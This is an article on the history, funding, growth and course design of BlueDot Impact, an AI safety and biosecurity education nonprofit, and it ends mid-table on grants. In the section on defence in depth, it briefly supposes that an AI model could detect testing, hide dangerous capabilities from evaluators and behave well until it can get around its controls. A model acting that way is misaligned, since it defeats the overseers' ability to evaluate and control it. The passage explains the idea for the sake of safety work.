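# BlueDot Impact: its origins, courses, growth and evidence of impact

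## From a Cambridge reading group to an independent organisation

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Participants do the reading on their own, then meet in small groups, called cohorts, to discuss it with a facilitator. The organisation grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, and now has its headquarters in San Francisco. More than 10,000 people had taken its courses by November 2026, according to its *About us* page.

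The first courses were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI alignment is the technical problem of making such systems pursue what their developers or users intend. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company policies that steer how people build and use AI. Around 2020, much of the interest in both fields came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. A local EA group, EA Cambridge, ran the first courses. Its legal name is Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British form of company set up to benefit a community.

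### The reading group and the first courses

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Nobody had settled whether newcomers needed to know any machine learning, so people turned up, could not follow the conversation and did not come back. The experienced members repeatedly explained the same basic ideas, and how much they got out of an evening depended on who else was there. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, because the weekly readings were not connected.

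Learning alone was not much easier. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The forum was unorganised, and beginners could not tell important posts from poorly thought-out ones. Conversations used up researchers' time on elementary questions and favoured people confident enough to ask.

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge talked this over with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. The original aim was to bring newcomers up to the level of the reading group. The organisers first tried the curriculum on people who already led AI safety groups elsewhere, partly so that they could facilitate later rounds. Ten signed up. From January to March 2021 Ngo led one cohort of five for seven weeks and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher,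 led the other.

Ngo then rewrote much of the curriculum, and EA Cambridge opened applications for a second round in late May. Erwan had expected about 50 applications, but the organisers have variously reported receiving 230, 258 and 268. Lockdowns may have helped, since many people were stuck at home and looking for things to do online. The organisers accepted 168 participants, limited partly by how many facilitators they could find, and 28 people from around the world facilitated the groups. Enough participants wanted to study governance that the organisers wrote a short alternative curriculum on it for the last three weeks.

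The cohorts met weekly for seven weeks from mid-July, and participants could then spend four more weeks on a small project. About 120 of the 168 (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, a good rate for a free online course. The organisers spent much of their time during those weeks finding other groups for people who had missed a session, which suggests the format would be hard to run at ten times the size.

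Some researchers in the field disliked the idea. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and thought that serious people could keep doing so. The organisers partly agreed. They accepted that someone willing to work through the sources alone was plausibly a promising researcher, and that there was not yet much for large numbers of graduates to move on to. But even very able people lose a lot of time building their own reading list, and they may never find the most important pieces.

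Other critics worried that a course about AGI would advertise AGI and lead more people to try to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers thought this was a reasonable worry at the time. They replied that most applicants said they were interested in safety, and later added that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made one course's contribution to the publicity trivial. The second reply is stronger, because what applicants say about their motives is weak evidence about the jobs they will take. BlueDot now lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both build frontier models, among the places where its alumni work.

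### A separate organisation, and a disputed name

EA Cambridge still ran the third round, from January to March 2022, which now had separate tracks for alignment and governance. By then the team was also developing courses in the same format on alternative proteins, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security. This was already a lot of work for a local group that had other programmes to run.

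Jamie Bernardi, who had run a reading group on AI safety papers in Cambridge, became the point person for the AI course in 2021. He had left a job as a machine-learning engineer to do safety research on a grant and planned to continue it while teaching, but the courses soon took up his time. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) attributed the decision to found BlueDot in August 2022 to growing demand for the courses. His co-founders were Will Saunter, from the same college, and Erwan, the previous executive director of EA Cambridge according to Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022).

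BlueDot Impact gave a more practical reason for the new organisation in its founding announcement in late 2022. The team wanted to "focus solely on the courses". The founders thought that many capable people were interested in neglected problems but needed support to change careers. They had spent the previous months working with teaching experts, building ways for participants to meet and collecting opportunities for graduates.

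BlueDot's early legal status is less clear. It called itself a "non-profit project" in the announcement and later a "nonprofit startup", but neither phrase identifies a legal form. BlueDot did not say in the announcement or in its later history whether the project left Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC at once or stayed inside it for a while, though the people and courses clearly carried over. Funding seems to have come slightly before the official start. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists a first grant to BlueDot of $2,009,000 in June 2022, two months before the founding date that Bernardi gives. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that the couple mainly fund, recommended the grant. This is probably the seed grant that Bernardi mentions, although he does not name the foundation.

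In the comments under the announcement, a reader asked why the founders had chosen "BlueDot" when another project in biosecurity already used the name. BlueDot replied that the team had discussed the clash in August and September, had taken advice from people inside and outside biosecurity, and did not expect serious problems. The team would always write "BlueDot Impact" in full, and for the time being the public would mostly see the names of individual courses. BlueDot added that people surveyed had strongly preferred the name to the alternatives.

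Another commenter asked whether the other BlueDot had agreed to this or had objected and been overruled. Nobody answered in the thread. Another, who had both BlueDots in their professional network, was "a little annoyed". The promised safeguards did not last well. BlueDot Impact launched its own biosecurity course in 2023, later dropped the separate course brands, and now often calls itself simply BlueDot. One of its web pages explains that it is neither the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases nor an AI note-taking app from San Francisco.

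### Growth, and what the numbers count

In 2023 the organisation moved to London and rebuilt many of the systems that ran its courses. At the start of that year it had a static web page, did not track attendance, and needed five to ten minutes of staff time to move one student to another cohort. By the end of the year it had automated those moves. In its review of the year, BlueDot Impact said it could now launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with no more staff. Bernardi had expected AI safety to stay a niche subject well into the 2020s, but public interest grew, and by autumn 2023 BlueDot was teaching British policymakers who were working on AI regulation.

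The table combines BlueDot's own counts of people, its staff numbers and locations, and the grants that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy have published. A dash means BlueDot's histories and adverts give no figure for that year.

| Year | People | Staff | Location | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 in the trial, 168 in the summer round | – | Cambridge | – |
| 2022 | 400 participants in the "first" AI safety course | – | Cambridge | $2,009,000 |
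| 2023 | "Trained 900" | – | London | $388,890 in June, $1,542,364 in July |
| 2024 | "Trained 3,500", probably a running total | – | London | $4,977,548, later reduced to $2,468,511 |
| 2025 | Over 5,000 since 2022, as of mid-year | 5 | London, with a San Francisco expansion announced | $25,649,888 over three years |
| 2026 | Over 7,000 in total by April, over 10,000 by November | 20 by November | San Francisco headquarters | $71 million raised in total since the start |

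The figures in the early rows are inconsistent. BlueDot's current history page gives 400 participants for 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, which makes 1,300 at most. But BlueDot's review of 2023 reported that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, with another 100 in a biosecurity pilot. Since roughly a quarter of people drop out, 2,000 graduates would imply about 2,700 starters, around twice the total from the history page. The gap is even wider if the 900 is a running total. The 400 may cover only one of the courses held in 2022, but BlueDot has not reconciled the figures.

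The 3,500 for 2024 on the history page is almost certainly a cumulative figure, though it looks like one year's intake. When it merged its course websites, BlueDot Impact wrote that it had "grown to train 3,500 people across 110 countries", which only makes sense as a total. A total also fits better with later figures. BlueDot Impact's *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, a job advert from mid-2025, put the total since 2022 at over 5,000, and a profile that BlueDot Impact was using in April 2026 put it at over 7,000. If 3,500 is a total, BlueDot Impact still grew rapidly in 2024, adding about 1,500 people counting from the 2,000 graduates, or 2,200 counting from the 1,300 on the history page.

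"Trained" seems too strong a word for what BlueDot is counting. Its 10,000 are people who "have taken" its courses, and it does not say whether that includes people who left after two sessions, or whether someone who takes two courses is counted twice. The wording suggests that the figure covers only the courses with cohorts and leaves out The Future of AI, a two-hour introduction that people take by themselves.

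The money is easier to trace, at least up to 2025, and nearly all of it came from one source. After the 2022 grant, BlueDot received two more in 2023, of $388,890 (Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2023)) and $1,542,364 (Good Ventures). For 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) first announced $4,977,548 over two years, which must be the "$5M" in BlueDot's history. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2024) now lists $2,468,511, after a change in February 2025. This is almost exactly half the original amount, so one of the two years may have been dropped, though neither funder gives a reason. Good Ventures lists a much larger grant after the 2024 one, of $25,649,888 over three years for general support.

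Together these grants come to about $32.1 million, or $34.6 million with the 2024 grant at its original size. In a post that appears to date from late 2025, BlueDot Impact said it had raised $34 million since 2022. Open Philanthropy's grants can therefore account for nearly all the money BlueDot had raised by then, and BlueDot was close to having a single donor.

By November 2026 the total had more than doubled, to $71 million. The listed grants do not account for about $39 million of this, and BlueDot does not name the donors on its history page. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, may well have given again. Several other large funders of AI safety also expanded their giving in 2026, so the money could equally have come from them, which would make BlueDot less dependent on one funder. BlueDot now passes some of the money on as grants of its own.

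BlueDot had only five full-time employees in mid-2025, and still described itself as a five-person team after starting its AGI Strategy course later that year. In spring 2026 the recruitment site Jack and Jill carried an advert for a head of operations to expand the team from 7 to 25 people and set up the San Francisco headquarters. By November BlueDot had 20 people, most of them in San Francisco and London, and planned to reach 50 within twelve months.

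### Finding applicants, and the plan for 100,000 a year

The organisers publicised the application form for the summer 2021 course on AI safety mailing lists and through EA groups' email list and Slack workspace, and offered each applicant a free book. Most of the people they reached this way already knew something about the subject. At the start of 2023, BlueDot still relied entirely on word of mouth. Its curriculum was free online, which helped somewhat, and by the end of that year BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups were using its materials to run their own courses.

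Starting a new course every month requires a steadier supply of applicants than starting one every four or five months. In 2025 BlueDot Impact advertised for a governance specialist who would spend a fifth of their time finding and assessing candidates. By late 2025 it was also approaching people directly, including entrepreneurs it hoped to persuade to start biosecurity companies.

In the mid-2025 job advert, BlueDot Impact set a much larger goal of training about 100,000 people a year by 2027, or roughly 300 a day. It planned to reach that number through The Future of AI, a course that people can take without a facilitator or a cohort.

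The target is still far off, judging by the published totals. These rose from over 5,000 people in mid-2025 to over 10,000 in November 2026, which is somewhat under 4,000 a year. The pace has increased since April 2026 to perhaps 5,000 a year, but the target is about twenty times that. The comparison is a bit unfair if the totals exclude The Future of AI, and a separate count for that course would resolve the question. BlueDot appears to have come much closer to two other goals in the same advert, which were to raise at least $25 million and to hire ten or more specialists. It has raised the money, and its staff has grown from 5 to 20.

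BlueDot's priorities may have changed. In late 2025 it was using the number 100,000 differently, as the number of people it thought the world needed working full-time on AI safety by 2030, up from about 2,000 at the time. In the April 2026 profile, it wrote that "training alone isn't enough" and that the goal was to get people working on the most important problems. Its current history page gives a growth target for staff but not for the number of people it hopes to teach.

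## How the cohorts work and who leads them

Every BlueDot course except The Future of AI needs a small group, a meeting time that suits everyone in it, and a facilitator. AGI Strategy, where most newcomers start, uses the current version of this format. The most detailed records come from an older course, AI Alignment. BlueDot closely reviewed the rounds of that course that began in March and June 2024.

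### Getting into a group

Applicants to AGI Strategy tell BlueDot which hours they have free, and BlueDot tries to place them with around eight peers who can meet at the same time, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. The alignment course worked in much the same way. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024), who developed the course's curriculum, explained that an AI system scored each application against set criteria, and then a staff member read it and made the decision. BlueDot had found in a pilot that the AI scores were as accurate as people's if the criteria were clear enough. It had added safeguards against bias but had not rigorously tested them. Most of the successful applicants it interviewed were surprised that a person was involved.

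Successful applicants confirmed their places by submitting the times they were free. A scheduling program then looked for times when people with similar experience could meet. Some applicants offered only single hours, which were too short for a two-hour session, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks. Of the confirmed participants, 93% attended their first meeting.

In summer 2021 EA Cambridge formed cohorts partly by hand. The organisers ranked participants and facilitators by their knowledge of AI safety, machine-learning skills and career stage. They took 15 participants with similar rankings, added three facilitators at about the same level, and sent all 18 a shared form on LettuceMeet, a scheduling website. A program written by Thomas Woodside then searched the answers for three weekly times when the batch could meet as three groups of five, each with a facilitator. A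 single form for everyone would have been unmanageable, and groups fixed in advance might have had no free hour in common.

The program worked well, but the form caused serious problems for people outside Britain. LettuceMeet showed people in India one hour a day instead of 24, so Erwan collected their availability on another site and copied it across. In California, the column headed Sunday ran from 4 p.m. Sunday to Monday afternoon. The form also showed the dates of the first week, and some people entered their availability for that week only. Even with a workable time, a few groups gradually lost all their members while others thrived. Erwan proposed closer matching and better vetting or training of facilitators.

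### Preparation and the discussion

BlueDot offers AGI Strategy over five days or part-time. Part-time participants spend three hours a week on reading and written exercises, then two hours on Zoom. The Zoom sessions rely heavily on the written work. In one popular activity, which BlueDot calls teach-swap-explain, each participant researches a different topic, explains it to someone else in the group, and then discusses it with everyone. The activity goes badly when two people pick the same topic or when one of them has barely researched theirs.

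BlueDot Impact has published a guide on how to avoid this by Chris, a doctor who facilitates its biosecurity groups. Two days before each session, Chris reminds the group to prepare and asks which topic each person is taking. Chris also writes out answers to the exercises, because having a worked answer for comparison makes it easier to challenge someone else's. Before the meeting, participants write what they learned and what they still want to ask in a shared Google document.

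The session starts with a few quiet minutes in which people comment on each other's notes. Chris then asks anyone who has come unprepared to reschedule. Chris used to let them stay and listen, but this still disrupted the session and they often turned up unprepared again.

Cameras and microphones are on by default, and people raise a virtual hand to speak. When someone has talked for a minute or two, Chris raises a hand too, to signal that they have about 30 seconds left. If they carry on, Chris sums up their point and moves to the next person. Participants do some of the exercises in breakout rooms, and Chris visits each room on mute. If next week's exercise has several options, the group divides them up before leaving.

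Chris offers these rules as a starting point, and other facilitators can run things differently. The content also varies. On the alignment course, participants role-played a scenario about AGI in one session and tried to break real AI models in another. Jones (2024) observed in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that groups had more productive discussions when the facilitator asked how to improve a proposal than when they only had to criticise it or say whether it was any good.

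### Cohorts compared with self-study

Anyone can read the course materials online without joining, so the group has to add something more. In interviews that BlueDot Impact held during the June 2024 alignment course, participants often mentioned accountability. Almost all of them did the required reading every week, and many said this was because they felt committed to their group or to BlueDot's staff. But everyone interviewed had completed the discussion sessions. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out, but none replied, so the interviews miss the people for whom accountability did not work.

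The discussions also cleared up confusion. When people had to explain an idea aloud, they realized they understood it less well than they had thought. Most participants had used AI models to explain difficult papers, and some discovered only in the session that the explanations contained made-up claims. The facilitator seems to have helped more with this than the other participants did. On very technical topics, sometimes neither person in a two-person breakout room knew the answer.

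In the feedback survey for the March 2024 course, the most common answer about what was most valuable was the resources and exercises, named in 63% of responses. Half named the group discussions, 24% named interactions with other participants, and 20% named the facilitators. People can use the resources and exercises on their own, but many might never finish the reading without a group meeting to prepare for.

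Jones compared the 74% of participants who came to the last discussion before the project phase in March 2024 with the 2% to 15% completion rates usual for eight-week online courses. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the groups, because BlueDot selects its participants and makes them commit to a time, whereas most large online courses let anyone enrol in a moment. Attending one late session is also easier than completing a course. A fairer test would assign some accepted applicants to a group and give the others only the curriculum.

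### The project phase

On the alignment course, four weeks of project work followed the discussions. In the October 2024 round, each group helped its members choose and narrow down their ideas. Participants then ran quick tests before spending at least four hours a week on their projects, with a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, according to BlueDot Impact's *Alignment project guidance*. They had to produce something public, such as a blog post or a video. Judges scored the results, and the best won prizes.

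BlueDot also reimbursed project costs. In the March 2024 round, the typical grant was £200, for expenses such as computing time. One participant had expected to need thousands of pounds to run some AI models. The scheme prompted them to work out the actual cost, which was about £10, and they paid it themselves without applying.

Projects are now a separate course for people who can already code, and AGI Strategy ends with its fifth session. Participants in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* spend 25 hours on a project and meet with an expert and around eight peers for an hour each week. BlueDot pays the expert $250 for each of four weekly sessions. Each payment covers the meeting and about four hours of individual support, and BlueDot expects the expert to get everyone in the group to publish, according to BlueDot Impact's *Mentor*.

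### Finding and paying facilitators

The number of places on a course depends on how many people are willing to lead groups. In summer 2021, five of the 28 facilitators took on two groups each. The facilitators were probably unpaid volunteers, though the organisers have not said so outright. They mentioned no pay for facilitators when they described that round, and when they asked facilitators what they had personally gained, the answers they listed were enjoyment, learning and contributing to the field.

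For the round that began in January 2022, EA Cambridge offered facilitators £800, which they could keep or donate. It wanted people with the right expertise to be able to take part whatever their finances, and it already expected a shortage of facilitators. Finding enough was still difficult. BlueDot Impact later recalled sending last-minute messages to people in its network, and called the shortage "a significant barrier to growth". It offered places on that year's alignment course to 342 people, who would fill about 68 groups of five. With five participants in a group, the facilitator's fee came to £160 per student, out of a total cost of roughly £440.

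The terms have changed twice since then. The table compares the early 2022 offer with the rates on the website of AI Safety Fundamentals, as the programme was later called, and in BlueDot Impact's 2026 advert, *Facilitator*. Each hourly figure is the pay for one group divided by the time organisers told facilitators to expect.

| | Early 2022 | AI Safety Fundamentals, about 2024 | AGI Strategy, 2026 |
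|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for one group | £800 | £1,180 | $1,250 ($250 a session) |
| Each extra group | – | £940 | $750 ($150 a session) |
| Expected time | 4 hours a week for 8 weeks | About 5 hours a week for 14 weeks | 5 hours for each of 5 sessions |
| Pay per hour | £25 | About £17 | $50 |
| Knowledge required | At least half of the readings | The curriculum, plus relevant work experience | Well beyond the curriculum |

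The hourly rates are rough. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* estimated only two to three hours of work a week for early 2022, which would make the £800 worth £33 to £50 an hour. AI Safety Fundamentals quoted £27 to £40 an hour, based on earlier facilitators' reports. But it paid £80 for a discussion week, so those rates allow only two to three hours of work, including the two-hour discussion. A new facilitator who prepared as advised would have earned much less per hour.

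BlueDot responded to the shortage by having fewer people lead more groups. Ordinary facilitators led one or two groups, while Teaching Fellows, a role that existed by the March 2024 course, led five to ten on part-time to full-time contracts. At that rate, seven to 14 people could have covered the 68 groups of 2022. Fellows earned the same fees per session as other facilitators, up to £9,640 for ten groups, according to BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*. They also helped to improve the curriculum. Applicants for the role had to lead a practice session with the interviewers playing the participants.

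BlueDot reported that Teaching Fellows taught better than standard facilitators and gave more useful feedback on the curriculum, though it published no figures comparing the two. The claim is plausible, because someone who leads the same session eight times in a week has many chances to improve it and can use the same preparation for all eight. But losing one Fellow leaves up to ten groups without a leader.

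Training also became longer. In 2021 facilitators could attend a one-hour workshop to practise handling a difficult discussion. AI Safety Fundamentals later gave them two weeks of training, with two hours of independent study and a two-hour group discussion each week. The training covered how to lead a discussion but not AI safety itself, which facilitators were supposed to know already.

By 2026 BlueDot wanted facilitators who would also spot talented participants and help them into work, as well as lead discussions. It paid an extra $250, the value of one session, for individual mentoring and similar help. It did not want people who preferred to lecture or who saw the job as easy money. Higher pay should attract more applicants, but fewer people can meet these requirements than could summarise half of a reading list, so facilitators may well be scarce again if BlueDot keeps growing.

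### What automation changed

In 2022, two staff spent two weeks assessing applications for the alignment course, and one person then worked full-time for three months on its logistics. By 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that the logistics took about 0.2 of a full-time post, equivalent to two to three weeks of work over three months. Software now sent the welcome emails, collected participants' availability, formed the groups and let participants switch groups when their plans changed.

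Participants still moved between groups a lot. During the March 2024 course they made 1,052 requests to switch, according to Jones. The software handled 85% of them, and staff handled the other 15%, nearly 160 requests. These were harder because usually none of the available sessions suited the participant. Staff also dealt with about 300 requests by email and 250 on Slack.

Software faults caused some of this work. At one point automatic switching broke, and staff had to handle a flood of requests. A bug in BlueDot's system for removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row also removed some of the wrong people, who then wrote in to ask why. But with more groups running, a participant who missed one session was more likely to find another at a convenient time.

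Developing the curriculum took more staff time than any other task on the March course, and the 0.2 figure does not seem to include it. Automation also does not reduce the two hours a facilitator spends with each group every week. According to BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses 2026*, BlueDot has made its discussion documents, facilitator training and almost all of its software public so that local groups can run their own versions of the courses.

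### Attendance and projects in 2024

Attendance fell slightly between the March and June alignment courses. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that attendance at session 8 was 67% in June, down from 71% in March. But Jones had earlier reported 74% for session 7 of the March course and 54% for session 8. These two figures were so far apart because session 7 was the last ordinary discussion and session 8 was the first project meeting, according to BlueDot Impact's session plans for facilitators. The 71% is therefore probably a revised figure for the last discussion. That would make the drop four percentage points, or seven if the original 74% was right. Jones suspected that attendance fell because an extra session had made the June course a week longer.

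The project results went the other way.

| | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submissions rated high-quality | – | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |

The 2023 figure is a poor baseline because that year's projects were more about career planning, while later ones required actual research, as BlueDot Impact explained when it revised the course. BlueDot also described 2023 as its first attempt at projects, although EA Cambridge had offered optional ones in 2021.

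March and June are easier to compare. In March, BlueDot broke up the groups after the discussions and put people with similar projects together. Participants then had to meet strangers, often at a new time, and one facilitator reported that the new groups were much less engaged and lost more members. In June, people stayed in their original groups. BlueDot gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, examples of good projects from March, weekly goals and check-ins, and clearer instructions for commenting on each other's work. It also tried giving them feedback on their projects, but Jones did not think this helped attendance.

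Because BlueDot made all these changes at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The participants may also have differed, since BlueDot had replaced all its adverts between the two courses. There is slightly more evidence for keeping groups together, which BlueDot also did on a governance course that began in April 2024. Its early analysis of that course suggested that more people continued into the project phase.

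Another problem with the quality ratings is that BlueDot had changed how it found judges. It had previously relied on its own staff, people it knew and some of the facilitators. For the June course it advertised the job and tested applicants by having them judge a project. The new judges may have been more generous or stricter than the old ones. Better presentation could also have raised the scores, because the criteria rewarded clear communication and participants now had a template for it. Jones thought participants' writing had improved only a little, and that most people's judgement about research ideas had gone from "poor" to "okay".

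The rise in submissions is more convincing because it does not depend on the judges. It also came from a course in which a smaller share of people were still attending when the discussions ended.

As attendance fell, some groups shrank faster than others, and BlueDot disbanded the smallest and moved their members to other groups. Participants lost people they had got to know or had to change their regular meeting time, and both they and the facilitators complained. In one case BlueDot gave a group and its facilitator little warning and no chance to carry on, which Jones called "likely a mistake". But leaving small groups as they were also risked complaints. After the March course, some participants had complained about poor attendance, including one whose group had only two or three regulars.

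## How the courses were redesigned and renamed

In 2025 BlueDot, which had already renamed the whole programme once, replaced the alignment course it had taught in 2024. AGI Strategy became the first course for most people, and the technical material moved to a second course, Technical AI Safety. Participants could now finish either course in about a week.

### Names, dates and lengths

BlueDot has not published exact launch dates for most of its courses, so "by" in the table means that a course already existed on that date.

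| Course | When | Length | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a separate governance track from January 2022 | 2021 to at least early 2023 | 7 weeks in summer 2021, later 8, plus a project | Newcomers; the alignment track assumed basic statistics and mathematical notation |
| AI Safety Fundamentals (AI Alignment and AI Governance) | By 2024 | For alignment, 7 or 8 weekly discussions plus a 4-week project | Technical people (alignment) and people interested in policy (governance) |
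| Biosecurity Fundamentals | Pilot in 2023 | – | About 100 people in the pilot |
| The Future of AI | By mid-2025 | 2 hours, without a group | Anyone |
| AGI Strategy | By September 2025 | 25 hours over 5 days or 5 weeks | Experts from other fields, future safety and governance staff, committed newcomers |
| Technical AI Safety | 2025 | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | Researchers, engineers, technical people early in their careers |
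| Frontier AI Governance | By early 2026 | 25 hours | Technical people considering governance, and new or experienced policy staff |
| Biosecurity (current version) | By early 2026 | 30 hours | Engineers, scientists, policy staff and entrepreneurs; no biology required |

The lengths of the last two courses come from a profile that BlueDot Impact was using around the start of 2026. In November 2026 it said its four main courses ranged from 25 to 40 hours, so one of these two is probably longer now. BlueDot Impact also offered a 90-minute introduction for complete beginners.

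Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* still used the original name while applications were open for the February 2023 round. By 2024, "AGI" in the name had become "AI". BlueDot does not seem to have given a reason, though the change might have pleased the early critics who thought the course advertised AGI. In 2025, BlueDot used "AGI" in a course name again, with AGI Strategy.

AI Safety Fundamentals, Biosecurity Fundamentals and Alternative Protein Fundamentals each had their own website until BlueDot Impact merged them into bluedot.org. This happened between late 2024 and mid-2025, judging by the 3,500 people BlueDot said it had trained at the time. BlueDot said it merged them because many students were taking both AI safety and biosecurity courses, staff had to copy every change from one site to the next, and a single name would make it clearer that one organisation ran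 all the courses. Past participants kept their certificates and their access to the materials.

### Why BlueDot redesigned the courses in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. It did far better than earlier models on tests of coding, mathematics and general reasoning. BlueDot Impact wrote that the results surprised even experts, and that its own courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming.

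o3 was probably not the only cause. The dated list of posts on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* includes a proposal by Jones for modular AI safety courses from 16 September 2024, three months before the announcement.

BlueDot's staff then interviewed more than 50 experts. They asked how soon AI could pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep under control, and how quickly the most advanced capabilities would reach bad actors. They also asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about bad actors tended to favour central government control over who trains and uses AI, while those most worried about concentrated power tended to favour decentralised training and work to make society more resilient.

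BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", a principle from safety engineering. A nuclear reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safe control rods, so that if one fails, another can still prevent a disaster. BlueDot divided work on AI safety into five layers of defence.

| Layer | Purpose | Example | People BlueDot wanted to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe actors from building dangerous AI | Controls on the computing power used for training | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts |
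| Detect | Find out what a system can do before it causes harm | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Interpretability researchers, auditors |
| Constrain | Control a system that has dangerous capabilities | Defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards | Alignment researchers, control engineers |
| Withstand | Help society survive attacks that use AI | Stronger biosecurity and cybersecurity | Crisis responders, security specialists |
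| Adapt | Manage the wider changes that AGI would bring | Economic policy reform | Economists, philosophers |

Within this framework, a supporter of central control can work on prevention and a supporter of decentralisation can work on resilience. But the framework does not resolve their disagreement. BlueDot argued that people should debate how thick each layer should be, not whether to have it, while someone who fears concentrated power might want no controls on training at all.

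The reactor analogy also depends on the safeguards failing independently, which may not be true for AI. A model that could tell when people were testing it might use that one ability to defeat two safeguards, by hiding a dangerous capability from the evaluators and by behaving well until it had a chance to get around its controls.

### Which of the planned courses appeared

BlueDot planned three levels of courses. The Future of AI, a starter-level course, already existed. The foundational level would have four parallel tracks: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Technical AI Safety for machine-learning engineers, and Defensive Engineering for people who build resilient infrastructure and emergency systems. The advanced level would offer programmes on specific problems, shaped by specialists whom BlueDot had yet to hire. BlueDot meant to launch the foundational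 courses first and the rest within about a year.

In February, Landes (2026) listed four current courses in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*. They were Biosecurity and three of the four foundational tracks, with governance now called Frontier AI Governance. The missing track was Defensive Engineering. BlueDot's home page listed the same four courses in November.

BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity* course covers part of the missing track. Its units follow a similar set of layers, from preventing engineered pandemics to detecting early infections and blocking transmission, and participants can study protective equipment or ways to make indoor air safer. But the course doesn't cover how to protect a power grid from cyberattacks.

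BlueDot has not launched a set of advanced courses either. The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint comes closest, since it gives priority to people who have finished the Technical AI Safety course.

### From research ideas to choosing a problem

Participants in Ngo's course spent most of their time on alignment as a research problem. After an optional introduction to machine learning, the version of the curriculum for the 2023 applications had seven weeks of reading and discussion:

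1. Artificial general intelligence
2. Goals and misalignment
3. Threat models and types of solutions
4. Learning from humans
5. Decomposing tasks for better supervision
6. Interpretability
7. Agent foundations, AI governance and careers in alignment

In the second week, for example, participants learned to distinguish two ways training can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong behaviour, so the system learns to do something they did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit the reward during training. One exercise was to describe a small experiment that would demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. Three more weeks covered particular lines of research, and the final week covered careers and two other subjects.

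AGI Strategy now has five units, according to BlueDot Impact:

1. The Race to AGI
2. Drivers of AI Progress
3. Pathways to Harm
4. Strategies for the AGI Transition
5. Start Contributing

The technical challenge is one of six parts of the fourth unit. Participants spend the whole fifth unit choosing a focus, studying one area in depth and planning what to do next. AGI Strategy also covers a wider range of risks. Its third unit deals with loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, while Ngo concentrated on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

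The two courses also differ in how they treat the timing of AGI. Ngo advised groups not to spend too much discussion time on when AGI would arrive, because most of the material did not depend on it. His main reading on the question summarized a forecast that AGI would probably arrive within four decades. In AGI Strategy, participants spend a unit on what drives AI progress and how it could accelerate. On the application page, BlueDot Impact quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on AI surpassing almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027.

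AGI Strategy takes 25 hours, about as long as the earlier course. Ngo recommended about two hours of preparation for each 90-minute discussion, or 24.5 hours over seven weeks. BlueDot has removed the project and compressed the timetable, at least for people who can set aside a week.

Most of the research topics have moved to Technical AI Safety. The course covers training methods that use human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, AI control and ways to supervise systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. In one exercise, participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour looking at how that company tests its models. A graduate of the six-week version in 2025 also described studying how small amounts of poisoned training data can affect models of any size.

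This division suits lawyers and security specialists, who no longer have to spend three weeks on training techniques to learn where they could contribute. But someone who stops after AGI Strategy may choose a strategy without understanding much about the technical methods it relies on. BlueDot strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy before Technical AI Safety, and the two courses together now take about 55 hours.

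### Grants, incubators and in-person programmes

By late 2026, a minority of BlueDot Impact's staff worked on courses. Of the 20 roles it listed, seven were under courses and nine were under in-person programmes, grants and "talent investing".

The rapid grants grew out of the project reimbursements that BlueDot launched for participants and facilitators in April 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. Two years later, BlueDot reported making 77 grants in the previous few months, worth just over $50,000 in total. Most paid for computing time, but BlueDot thought some of the best grants had funded other things. AI Safety Poland received $4,800 to organise meetups, and one person received $8,000 to leave a startup programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. BlueDot therefore opened the scheme to events and community work, raised the maximum grant to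 $10,000 and said it wanted to triple the total.

It went far beyond that. The maximum is now $20,000, and BlueDot Impact's *Grants* gives the following totals for its four schemes.

| Scheme | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1,359 | $4.3 million | About $3,200 |
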